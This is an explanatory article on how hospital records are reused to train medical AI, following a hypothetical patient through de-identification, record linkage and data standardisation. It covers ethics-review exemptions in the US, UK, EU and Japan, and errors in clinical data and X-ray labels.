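# Who Supervises the Reuse of Hospital Records for Medical AI

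## What happens to a hospital record on its way to an AI model?

Medical AI is software that estimates a patient's risk of an illness, reads a scan or suggests a diagnosis. Developers build much of it by training a model on the records of past patients. Hospitals make those records to care for their patients. Using a record for anything other than that patient's care, such as research or training a model, is called secondary use. It now happens on a very large scale. In the United States alone, Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues (2026) counted 23 national networks that pool or connect electronic health records (EHRs) in *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI*. A few cover fewer than a million patients, and several cover more than 100 million.

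Kukhareva and colleagues divide the path from hospital record to working AI tool into seven stages: recording the data, protecting privacy, converting to a common format, pooling and linking, training the model, adjusting it to a new hospital, and using it there. The order of the middle stages varies between projects.

### From the ward to the training set

Ruth Adler is 61 and lives in an American city. She comes into hospital with pneumonia and spends four days in intensive care, where her kidneys begin to fail on the third day. Her stay produces several kinds of data. Staff enter diagnosis codes for the pneumonia and the kidney injury. The laboratory reports her level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Her record also includes chest X-rays, continuous traces from the bedside monitor, and pages of free-text notes by nurses and doctors.

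Much of this material is hard for a computer to process. According to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026), around 80% of British patient data is not in a standard format. American hospitals have a similar problem. Kukhareva and colleagues found that laboratory results and information on whether patients took their medicines may be missing, coded differently from site to site, or present only in the notes.

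Next, the hospital's data engineers extract the parts of the record that a project wants. For example, under the *Data Requests* instructions from CHoRUS, an American project that collects intensive-care records for AI, hospitals upload coded tables, scans and monitor traces. Each hospital keeps its notes, runs language software over them and sends only the standard medical concepts that the software finds. So if a nurse wrote that Adler's daughter thinks Adler stopped taking her water pills last week, the project receives that remark only as a coded drug entry, if it receives it at all.

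The hospital also removes names and other direct identifiers, which makes the data de-identified. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial*, a 2026 paper, describes how researchers did this for one American dataset. They shifted every date by a random amount but kept the intervals within each patient's record, gave patients and visits new random numbers, and left out photographs of fingers, palms and toes, which could identify patients as fingerprints do. Adler's record would give a false admission date but still show her kidneys failing on day three. If a code replaces her name so that later entries about her can be added to her record, the data are pseudonymised. Some people may still be recognisable from the remaining data.

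Adler has also seen a heart specialist at another hospital across town, and a model would do better with both records. The United States has no universal patient number, so someone has to work out that the two records belong to the same woman, ideally without either hospital sharing her name. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial method for this in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*. Each hospital's software combines identifying details, such as last name, first initial, sex and date of birth, and puts them through a one-way hash, a calculation that turns the text into a string of characters from which nobody can recover the original. The same details give the same string at both hospitals. A third party then compares the strings for 18 combinations of details per patient and scores how likely two records are to match.

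How well this works depends heavily on how strict the user makes the setting. Bell and colleagues searched Cedars-Sinai, whose main hospital is five miles away from UCLA Health's, for records of 849,157 UCLA Health patients. At the middle setting, the method found 92.2% of the matches, and 99.4% of the matches it made were correct. At the strictest setting, a manual check found no errors, but the method found only 30.6% of the matches. (The true number of shared patients is unknown, so the 92.2% and 30.6% are shares of the matches found by either this method or the hospitals' ordinary matching system.) The false matches included twins, and people with similar common names who happened to share a birthday. Too strict a setting would leave Adler's heart disease out of her history, while too loose a setting may add someone else's records to it.

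The two hospitals will also have stored the same facts differently, so the project converts everything to a common format, such as the widely used OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) data model. Under *Structured EHR Data*, CHoRUS's procedure for this step, hospitals translate their diagnosis, drug and laboratory codes into OMOP's standard concepts and convert doses and measurements to standard units. Software proposes the translations, and clinical experts review those for the most frequent codes. Information can be lost when a local code has no exact equivalent. In the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, a large American research database, sites first translated their data into one of four intermediate formats, and the data were then translated again into OMOP. Kukhareva and colleagues point out that each translation risks losing information.

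The data a model finally learns from can be quite simple. *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*, a May 2026 announcement from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), a format that turns a record into a timeline with three facts per entry: which patient it concerns, when something happened, and what it was. A model can then learn to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Developers who do this with enough records get a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that they then adapt to many tasks. A developer with a narrower aim might use only the first two days of laboratory results to predict which patients' kidneys will fail on the third. Either way, Adler's stay is one timeline among many, and the model's developers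 don't need to know who she is.

If the result is a kidney alarm and a hospital in another state installs it, that hospital has to connect the alarm to its own record system, decide what a nurse should do when it goes off, and usually adjust it to local patients. Most models never reach this stage. Kukhareva and colleagues found 34 published models or algorithms built on the national networks, of which only four (according to their text) or six (according to their table) had reached patients or a forward-looking trial. Others may have done so after publication.

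### Why one hospital's records are not enough

The simplest reason to use records from many hospitals is to get enough cases. If a disease affects one admission in 50,000, a hospital with 25,000 admissions a year will see it about once every two years, too rarely to train a model. A hundred such hospitals will see about 50 cases a year. In *AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Daly, Delen and colleagues (2026) name small samples and scattered data as the main difficulty in building AI for rare diseases.

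Developers also want records from varied patients, because a model trained on a narrow group may work badly for everyone else. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a 2026 analysis of 171 studies, found that 95.1% of the patient groups with a known location came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from a low-income country. The American networks run by record-software companies hold millions of records, but according to Kukhareva and colleagues, they often over-represent insured or urban patients.

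The next step is testing the model on records from other hospitals, which is the only way to find out how well it works there. A model nearly always performs best at the hospital where it was developed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review of six studies, found lower performance at outside sites in all six. In the worst case, a scan-reading model still caught about 85% of the patients who had the condition, but its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly cleared) fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients. False alarms therefore rose from 6 to 30 per hundred people without the condition. In another study, the accuracy of a model trained at several hospitals fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.1%. Six studies are too few to show how large the drop usually is.

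*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, another 2025 review, covers alarms like the one in Adler's story. Only a third of the studies it reviewed had tested their models on outside data. In those that had, the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who goes on to have the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, treats such drops in performance as the expected result of changing the data.

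None of this proves that all the records should be kept in one place. Kukhareva and colleagues note that a local model may beat a national one when the outcome depends on how a particular hospital works and documents. Matthew McDermott, who leads the MEDS project, told Columbia DBMI that a cancer centre and a children's clinic look at patient data so differently that merging their data before training may make little sense. Testing a model at twenty hospitals requires access to each hospital's records, but the records don't have to be combined.

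### Three ways of sharing

In the oldest arrangement, the pooled copy, each hospital sends its de-identified records to a central database, whose operator may pass copies on to researchers or companies. This is convenient for developers, who can use any software and combine the data with other sources. But once a copy has left, the hospital has to rely on contracts and the good behaviour of whoever holds it.

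In a secure data environment, approved users analyse the records inside a computer system and cannot take copies away, though the records may still be pooled there. Daly and colleagues describe a cloud system from the company Oracle in which researchers can analyse de-identified records of over 100 million patients and train models on them without downloading the data. According to the House of Lords Library, England has a national environment, which NHS England runs, and ten regional ones.

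The remaining option is to leave the records in each hospital and run the analysis there. Ten South Korean teaching hospitals did this for *A Multicenter Propensity Score-Matched Cohort Study of Preoperative Antiplatelet Therapy* (2026). All ten had converted their records to OMOP, so each could run an identical program on its own computers. They shared only aggregate results. Developers can train a model in a similar way, through federated learning, in which hospitals exchange updates to the model instead of records. MEDS also lets researchers share training code without moving the data, and institutions in 12 countries have adopted it.

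### Who could check, and when

Under British and European law, one organisation, the data controller, is responsible for all of this. It decides why and how personal data are used. For patient records, the controller is typically the hospital trust or the family doctor's practice. A shared database also has a controller, which in the secure data environment for North East England and North Cumbria is the regional NHS board that plans and funds local care. A controller can do the checking itself or give the work to others, and someone could step in at four points.

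One is ethics review of the purpose. Before research on people starts, an ethics committee decides whether the study is worth its risks and whether patients need to give consent. Americans call this committee an institutional review board, and the British call it a research ethics committee. For the Korean study, a single university hospital's board approved the protocol and waived consent because the researchers were looking back at de-identified records. Often no committee reviews the research. *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2023) lists the United States and the United Kingdom among the countries that allow de-identified data to be shared with limited ethics review or none.

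The hospitals that supply the data and the project that collects them usually handle quality review, a separate check of whether the records are accurate and complete. CHoRUS requires its hospitals to run automated quality software before each upload, and its conversion procedure adds a manual review of at least ten patients for each major type of data. Under CHoRUS's *Chart Review*, clinically trained reviewers also check 10% of the charts each hospital submits, with a minimum of about 200, for eight specific concepts. These are the project's own rules, and other projects may do much less.

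Calling clinical data "unreviewed" can mean either that no ethics committee has considered the new use (no ethics review) or that nobody has checked the records for accuracy and completeness (no quality review). Either review can happen without the other. Reviewers might check Adler's chart line by line for a project that no ethics committee has seen. An ethics committee might also approve a sound study whose file on Adler contains another woman's blood results.

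When somebody asks to use a database, its data access committee decides whether they may and for what purpose. Cheah and Piasecki (2020), in *Data Access Committees*, recommend members from senior management, data management, ethics and the relevant research fields, plus some independent members. They do not want these committees to copy ethics committees, which they say exist to protect people from research and so tend to treat researchers as possible threats. A data access committee, they argue, should also promote sharing and treat applicants as likely collaborators. Their proposal covers data from research studies but not records made during care. McKay and colleagues, writing about medical databases more broadly, want data access committees to take on ethical review because they already receive requests for de-identified data. They concede that some committees consist of only one or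 two people from the research group that holds the data.

*Antibiotic use and survival from breast cancer*, a 2025 study of patients in England and Wales, used QResearch, an English database that an ethics committee approves as a whole once a year. QResearch's own scientific committee approved this particular analysis. According to NHS England's *Transparency Notice*, its own Data Access Request Service vets applicants to England's national secure data environment and their purposes. For a commercial database such as Oracle's, the licence determines which questions a customer may study, and often only organisations that contribute data get access.

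The last step is the output check, in which someone inspects the files a user wants to take out of a secure data environment to make sure they contain no patient-level records. *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (Ball, 2025) describes the process in the North East and North Cumbria environment. The researcher fills in a form, and a designated reviewer approves the file, rejects it or sends it back, normally within five working days. Only aggregated results may leave, and they may not include any count below ten. For the most sensitive data, a second, independent reviewer must also agree.

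That policy also bars researchers from taking out trained AI models, unless the data access committee approves an exception and there is a legal basis for it. If Adler had been a patient there, developers could have trained the kidney alarm on her record inside the environment, but they could not have delivered the alarm to another hospital without such an exception. Developers with a pooled copy don't face this restriction, because they already have the records.

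## Why can hospital records be reused for AI without an ethics committee's review?

Most rules on medical research protect people whom a researcher can identify. In the United States, once Ruth Adler's hospital has removed enough identifying details from her record, she no longer counts as a research subject, and federal privacy law no longer covers the record. A developer can then train a model on it without any ethics committee considering whether the model is a good idea. The result is often similar in Britain and the European Union (EU), though the laws differ. Japan has passed a law that will let developers use medical histories without consent, in some cases with names still attached.

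### The American rules, step by step

Most US federal agencies apply a set of regulations called the Common Rule (45 CFR 46) to research on people that they conduct or fund. Many universities also follow it for research on people without federal funding. A company that trains a model with its own money may not have to follow it.

Suppose a federally funded university team wants Adler's record for its kidney alarm. Whether an institutional review board has to review the project depends on the answers to three questions:

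1. Is it research? The Common Rule covers systematic investigations designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Building a new kidney alarm and publishing the results would qualify. A hospital that only adjusts an alarm it already owns to its own wards can usually treat this as quality improvement, which needs no board.
2. Does it involve human subjects? A human subject is a living person whom the researchers deal with directly, or whose identifiable private information they obtain, use or generate. Nobody on the team will ever meet Adler, so the answer depends on whether the researchers know who she is or could readily find out. If they couldn't, the project is not human-subjects research and the Common Rule doesn't apply. (It doesn't cover the dead either. Had Adler died in intensive care, only privacy law would have protected her record, for 50 years.)
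3. Is it exempt? Some research on identifiable records does involve human subjects but is exempt from most of the Common Rule, including full board review. Researchers may read identifiable records if their own notes don't readily identify anyone and they don't contact the patients or try to re-identify them. Since 2019 they may also use identifiable records when federal privacy law already regulates that use.

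Someone still has to decide whether a project is exempt or falls outside the rule. Federal guidance advises institutions not to leave this decision to the researchers, and staff in the board's office often make it. They have to establish what kind of data the team will receive, without having to weigh the project's risks against its benefits as a board does in a full review.

### How much a hospital has to remove

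The Common Rule has historically set no technical standard for de-identified data, according to the World Health Organization's report on ethics review, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). American hospitals mostly rely on the standard in the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HIPAA binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors who handle data for them. Armoundas and Loscalzo (2026) note in *Do world-wide policy initiatives for regulating health care related artificial intelligence safeguard...* that many health apps and wearable device makers fall outside it.

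HIPAA offers two routes to de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital works through a list of 18 kinds of identifier and removes them all:

- names, and places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a postal code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in that area)
- all dates more precise than a year, and exact ages above 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet (IP) addresses
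- numbers for Social Security, medical records, health plans, accounts, and certificates or licences
- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left.

The other route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge examines the data, concludes that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and documents the reasons. The regulation gives no number for "very small", and the government doesn't license the experts. Hospitals can use this route to keep details that Safe Harbor would remove. For example, two hospitals might match Adler's records using hashed strings, but these are derived from her name and date of birth, so they need an expert's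 approval.

HIPAA also has a category between identifiable and de-identified records, called the limited data set. The hospital removes names, contact details and other direct identifiers but may leave exact dates, cities and full postal codes. The data remain protected health information. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients, but the hospital doesn't need the patients' consent.

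| | Safe Harbor | Expert determination | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to remove | The hospital, from a list of 18 | An expert, case by case | The hospital, from a shorter list |
| Adler's admission date | Year only | Depends on the expert | Exact date may stay |
| Her address | State, usually part of the postal code | Depends on the expert | City and full postal code may stay |
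| Contract with the recipient | Not required | Only if the expert makes it a condition | Required |
| HIPAA still applies | No | No | Yes |

If the team needs Adler's name, HIPAA requires either her written authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board or a separate privacy board. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. So even a project that is exempt under the Common Rule may go before a committee, though only for a review of privacy.

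### Fourteen ethics boards and one intensive-care dataset

The intensive-care project CHoRUS is an example of this. *First-Day Glycemic Exposure and 28-Day Mortality in the ICU* (Odera, Blas Achic and colleagues, 2026) describes GlucoSurvAI, a model built with CHoRUS data that estimates, from a patient's first day in intensive care, whether the patient will die within 28 days. The study started with 18,868 admissions at 13 hospitals and ended with 8,048 patients at seven of them.

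The study's ethics statement lists 14 contributing institutions, including Duke, Columbia, the Mayo Clinic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the statement, each institution's board waived ethics approval and consent because the study used "fully de-identified data classified as Exempt or Not Human Subjects Research".

"Not human-subjects research" and "exempt" are different legal findings. A board that classed the study as not human-subjects research decided that the Common Rule didn't apply, because the researchers couldn't readily identify anyone. A board that classed it as exempt accepted that the study involved human subjects but put it in a category that needs no full review. Odera and colleagues don't report which board made which finding.

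The only thing the statement shows any of the 14 boards considering is the status of the data. It contains no sign that a board assessed what GlucoSurvAI was for, who might use it, or whether it would work equally well for everyone, and neither finding requires a board to do so. (The boards may have discussed more than the authors published. Each institution keeps its own protocol number, which readers can request.)

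Odera and colleagues name five people, two of them physicians and one with a law degree, who carried out an "ethical review of this data" with the board of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Local boards, privacy officers and hospital lawyers added their own checks. The ethical review seems to have covered the dataset as a whole rather than each model later trained on it. Odera and colleagues don't say which questions the five considered or whether they were independent of the project.

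The method of de-identification is also a little unclear. The hospitals used "Safe Harbor and/or Expert Determination" and then shifted the dates. But a hospital that had followed Safe Harbor strictly would have had only years left, with no dates to shift. The study also included patients aged up to 105, whereas Safe Harbor puts everyone over 89 into one group. So at least some of the hospitals probably relied on an expert.

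A board that had looked at the purpose could have asked about two issues that removing Adler's name does not address. Black patients with high blood sugar died more often than white patients in the study, as did patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown. A hospital could also use a predicted risk of death to watch someone more closely, or to decide when to stop treatment.

Odera and colleagues state that they followed the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research. The 2024 version is stricter about databases. In Armoundas and Loscalzo's summary, patients should consent to the storage and foreseeable reuse of identifiable or re-identifiable data, and an ethics committee should approve and monitor the database. The Declaration isn't law, and how far it applies to a dataset like CHoRUS depends on whether the records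 count as re-identifiable.

### Britain and the European Union

British researchers also do not need an ethics committee's review if they use records from ordinary care and cannot identify the patients. WHO lists research on anonymised health data, supplied under an agreement, among the kinds that need no ethics approval in the United Kingdom. The operator of a database may still ask a committee to approve the whole database, as QResearch does, and researchers can then carry out studies within the terms of that approval without applying to a committee for each one.

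The common-law duty of confidentiality covers identifiable records. Doctors and nurses treating Adler may share what she tells them for her care. To share it for research, an English hospital would need her consent or another legal basis, usually an approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. An independent panel, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, advises on these approvals. It considers whether the work is in the public interest and whether it would be practical for the researchers to ask for consent or use anonymous data instead.

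The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave the AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned of acute kidney injury. According to WHO, both parties claimed implied consent, and no research ethics committee approved the project. In 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner found that the trust had broken data protection law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain kept its own version, draws the line in a different place from HIPAA. Anonymous data fall outside it, but pseudonymised data generally do not. If Adler's hospital replaced her name with a random code and kept the key, an American developer could treat her record as de-identified, while a European hospital would still be handling personal data. (The EU's Court of Justice complicated this in September 2025, when it ruled that pseudonymised data are not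 necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no means of identifying anyone.)

The GDPR still allows personal data to be used for scientific research without consent, provided that the law permitting it includes "suitable and specific measures" to protect people's rights. WHO points out that the regulation neither lists these measures nor distinguishes academic from commercial research. Review by an ethics committee could be one such measure, but the GDPR doesn't require it, so whether it is needed depends on national law. The EU's new data permits will add a decision by a public authority.

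None of this is inevitable. The Indian Council of Medical Research requires ethics review for the secondary use of medical records, according to WHO.

### Japan drops the consent requirement

Japan has gone further than the others on consent. Its parliament amended the Act on the Protection of Personal Information on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated the amendment a week later, according to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). The amendment is not yet in force, and MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026) gives July 2028 as the latest date for it to take effect.

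Under current law, a Japanese business generally needs a patient's consent to obtain a medical history or to pass personal data to another organisation. The amendment removes that requirement when the recipient uses the data only to produce statistics or to develop AI that qualifies as statistical work. The finished statistics or model must no longer correspond to particular individuals. The supplier and recipient must have a written agreement and publish who is sharing data and for what purpose. The recipient may not use the data for anything else. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules of 1 October would put each deal on a public web page that search engines can read.

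The most contentious question in the Diet was whether hospitals could give developers records with names. *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (Watanabe, 2026), a lawyer's account of the debate, reports that the government acknowledged the exception can cover unpublished medical histories with names and addresses. The government rejected a general duty to remove names first, because much of the data is unstructured and removing them would burden hospitals. However, a hospital would break the law if it passed on names that the developer clearly didn't need and that the hospital could easily have removed. The minister in charge gave the example of follow-up scans for pancreatic cancer, where a developer has no use for names.

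Opposition members objected that the general privacy law would now be looser than Japan's special law on medical data, which lets only certified operators handle such records. The government replied that the two laws have different purposes and that requiring certification would defeat the aim of encouraging data use. An expert witness objected that training a foundation model doesn't anonymise the data, because someone may be able to recover personal information from the model. The government called that risk extremely low, since the law requires an output that is no longer information about individuals. But that requirement doesn't show that a given model meets it. The Japan Medical Association called the exception "extremely dangerous", according to a subheading in FACTA's *「個情法」改悪／本人の同意なき商業利用／「要配慮個人情報」ダダ漏れ* (2026).

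Removing the consent requirement doesn't automatically remove the need for ethics review or a doctor's duty of confidentiality. Watanabe reports the health ministry's position that a doctor who shares records under the exception could still breach that duty, although complying with the new conditions would count in the doctor's favour. The Diet's upper house asked the government to explain how the exception fits with confidentiality and with Japan's ethical guidelines for medical research. The request appears in 個人情報保護委員会's *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026), the privacy regulator's outline of the draft rules. Until the government explains this, a Japanese hospital can't be sure whether a project like the kidney alarm would need an ethics committee's review.

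### Is the exemption justified?

Even critics of the American and British exemptions accept much of the reasoning behind them. McKay and colleagues, who want more ethical review, call the reasons "well grounded" in research ethics. Ethics committees exist largely to protect the individuals in a study. They have little to protect patients from if nobody can identify the patients from their records and the research doesn't involve giving them drugs or drawing their blood.

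Review also takes time that committees may not have. WHO warns that AI lets researchers produce studies so quickly that a wider mandate could overwhelm the committees. If every CHoRUS institution had fully reviewed GlucoSurvAI, the model would have needed 14 reviews, and the next model trained on the same records would have needed 14 more. *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue and Viberg Johansson, 2026) argues that slow procedures can even make data less safe by pushing researchers into workarounds such as local copies and informal file transfers. That seems plausible, though the paper cites an interview study of how researchers see the rules and gives no figures on how often such workarounds happen.

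The exemption depends on what the data contain, even though many harms come from how the data are used. McKay and colleagues describe an American algorithm, affecting millions of people, that used patients' past healthcare costs as a measure of how much care they needed. Black patients had historically cost less than white patients, so the algorithm wrongly rated them as lower risk. De-identifying the records would not have prevented this, because the error came from the choice of what to predict.

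Commercial use raises a similar problem. McKay and colleagues expect companies to do much of the work of bringing medical AI to market because they have the engineers and the money. But a company doesn't owe patients a doctor's professional duties, and it may keep the resulting tool proprietary. Patients could then supply the records for a diagnostic tool that their own hospital can't afford. All of this assumes that de-identification works, which is disputed.

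Having the existing committees review every project would fix only one of the two kinds of weakness that Ferretti and colleagues find in ethics committees, a distinction McKay and colleagues adopt. Ending the exemption would fix the purview weakness, which means that a project never reaches the committee, for example because its data are de-identified. The committees would still have a functional weakness, which means that they lack the expertise to judge the projects they review, particularly the risks and benefits of AI for whole groups of people. A board used to checking consent forms, for example, might well have approved the cost-based algorithm.

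The Common Rule also limits what American boards may consider. Even in a full review, they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board could reasonably conclude that a model's later use in hospitals is outside its remit. The case against the exemption is therefore a much stronger argument for having somebody examine these projects than for sending them to today's boards.

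### What the World Health Organization recommends

WHO's 2026 report starts from the traditional scope of ethics review: research in which scientists interact with people, alter their surroundings or use identifiable data. Training a model on de-identified hospital records often involves none of these, and WHO accepts that such work may be exempt. The report doesn't specify which AI projects need an ethics committee, but it says an exempt study may still need other oversight, such as from a data access committee or a new specialised body.

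WHO relies on the guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences for records that hospitals collected without consent to later research. These guidelines allow an ethics committee to waive consent if the research would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk to the patients or to the group they belong to. WHO thinks this standard should apply to AI research too. The inclusion of groups gives a committee grounds to consider harms that the American identifiability test leaves out.

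WHO also suggests, as one option, sorting projects by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. Committees would examine projects with high or unacceptable risk, while those with limited or no risk might get a faster check for quality and social value. Some uses of AI, such as a more sophisticated regression on existing data, may need no ethics review. WHO doesn't specify where a model like GlucoSurvAI would fall. Inoue and Viberg Johansson would streamline review for routine, low-risk uses, but they list model training among the uses that may call for more oversight.

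Much would depend on who assigns the risk level, since a developer has an interest in a low rating. WHO suggests that committees could require researchers to submit an independent risk assessment that classifies the risk and gives the reasons.

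## What goes wrong when nobody has checked the records for accuracy?

An ethics committee can approve a project whose data are wrong. Ruth Adler's record, like most, will contain mistakes. They probably did her little harm, because her doctors could examine her, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague what a note meant. A developer who receives the record two years later can do none of this. Training software treats each entry as a fact about the patient, but many entries reflect how the hospital writes notes, orders tests and sends bills as much as they reflect the patient's health.

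### Yesterday's note, copied into today's

American hospital doctors write a new progress note on each patient every day, and the quickest way is to copy and edit yesterday's note. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) searched 104 million notes on almost two million patients at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a ten-word sequence that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Of all words, 50.1% were duplicates, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. The method misses paraphrases, but it may count text from shared templates as duplicated.

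Duplicated text isn't necessarily wrong, since Adler had heart disease on both Monday and Thursday. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, measured how often it was wrong in one intensive care unit in Oregon. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes by residents (doctors in training) with medication records, scan reports and signed orders. The reviewer found at least one error in 149 of the notes (86%), and the average was about three per note. Most errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan didn't mention. Another 28% contradicted the record. For example, one note listed an antipsychotic drug as withheld when the patient was still getting it. The remaining 11% were out of date.

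These figures come from one unit and one reviewer. Copying may not have caused all the errors, because only the outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose.

Outdated statements could be especially harmful to a kidney alarm. Suppose a resident writes on Adler's first day that her kidneys are working normally, and colleagues copy the sentence into later notes until Adler is discharged. Language software like the kind CHoRUS hospitals run on their notes could then record her kidneys as normal on day three, when they were failing. A model that used only her creatinine results would avoid this error, because those usually enter the record straight from the laboratory.

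AI scribes, which draft the note from the conversation between doctor and patient, may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) reports less copied text in AI-assisted notes at a network of emergency departments. However, the study didn't measure the notes' accuracy, and scribes can add new errors.

### Tests nobody ordered and codes somebody billed

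Doctors tend to order a test when something worries them, so the order is a clue to what the doctor thinks. A model can learn from these orders to flag patients whose doctors are already worried. Such a model looks accurate in testing but gives doctors no new information.

The record-software company Epic has a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who gives antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for that version's poor results. The second version addressed the earlier concerns, but missing tests still cause problems. Without a blood count, its scores vary so much in a patient's first hour that Epic recommends disregarding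 them. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

The outcome a model learns to predict can also depend on what doctors suspected. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Under these widely used research criteria, a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would count as not having it. A model trained on such data would learn to predict that similar patients don't have sepsis.

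Diagnosis codes have a different weakness because American hospitals use them to get paid. Under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, a secondary diagnosis such as acute kidney injury can raise the payment for a stay. The hospital therefore has a reason to search Adler's record for signs of kidney injury, and less reason to code a mild problem that doesn't change the bill. If one hospital searches harder than another, its patients will appear to have more kidney injuries even if they are equally ill.

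### Labels that software takes from X-ray reports

Researchers have closely studied data errors in public collections of chest X-rays, which outsiders can obtain and check. A developer needs a label for each image, such as "pneumonia" or "enlarged heart". Having radiologists label hundreds of thousands of images would cost too much, so the creators of these collections mostly used software to extract labels from reports that radiologists had already written.

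*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) was an early audit of ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, examined 50 images for each label, counting a label as correct when in doubt. Only 14% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed the lung disease of that name. The other 86% showed air trapped under the skin, which doctors also call emphysema. Of the images labelled as a collapsed lung, 80% contained a chest drain, which meant the patient had already received treatment. A model could score well on these images by detecting drains, and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

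*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, describes a later move from keyword rules to language models, which are better at recognising when a report rules something out. But many developers still use collections that older software labelled. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two such collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. The radiologists agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels. At least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 of the 120 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of those. The software had apparently misread the report, for example by finding pneumonia in a sentence that ruled it out.

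The sample contained 20 images for each of six labels, so these figures aren't error rates for the whole collections. The "lung cancer" label had the lowest agreement, at 15% to 40%, but Rafferty and Rajan had renamed it from "lung lesion", so some of the disagreement may come from the renaming.

Better labeling software can't recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) compared MIMIC-CXR's labels with fresh readings by radiologists for 2,160 sets of X-rays. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 sets, but the labels recorded it in only 14 of those. In 55 of the 1,066 missed cases, the original report said there was no enlarged heart. In the other 1,011 (95%), the report didn't mention one, probably because radiologists in a busy hospital write about the urgent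 problem and leave out a stable condition.

This is compatible with the findings of Rafferty and Rajan, whose radiologists agreed with 80% and 95% of the enlarged-heart labels in MIMIC-CXR. Rafferty and Rajan started from images that had the label, whereas Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues started from patients who had the condition. The label is usually right, but it is often missing for patients who should have it. How often it is missing is uncertain, because 1,998 of the 2,160 sets carried the label "No Finding", and a sample with so many uneventful reports probably exaggerates the problem.

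Fresh readings by radiologists aren't a perfect standard either. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultants labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and separately labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 conditions, 59% of the findings in the image labels were negative in the report labels, and 40% of the findings in the report labels were negative in the image labels. In some of the second group, the report may have been right, because its author knew the patient's history and the consultants did not.

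The choice of labels also affected which model looked best. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of fine-tuned models once by the image labels and once by the report labels. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A hospital choosing among these models could easily buy a different one depending on which labels the tester used.

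One remedy is to change how radiologists write reports. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (2026) offers intensive-care X-rays with structured reports that grade each finding, so developers don't have to extract labels from free text.

### How a good label produces bad training data

Labels can be almost 95% accurate overall even when about half of the patients they mark as having a condition don't have it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients develop kidney injury, and a developer labels the patients from diagnosis codes. If the labels have a sensitivity of 90%, they correctly mark 450 of the 500 patients with the injury. If their specificity is 95%, they also wrongly mark 475 of the 9,500 patients without it.

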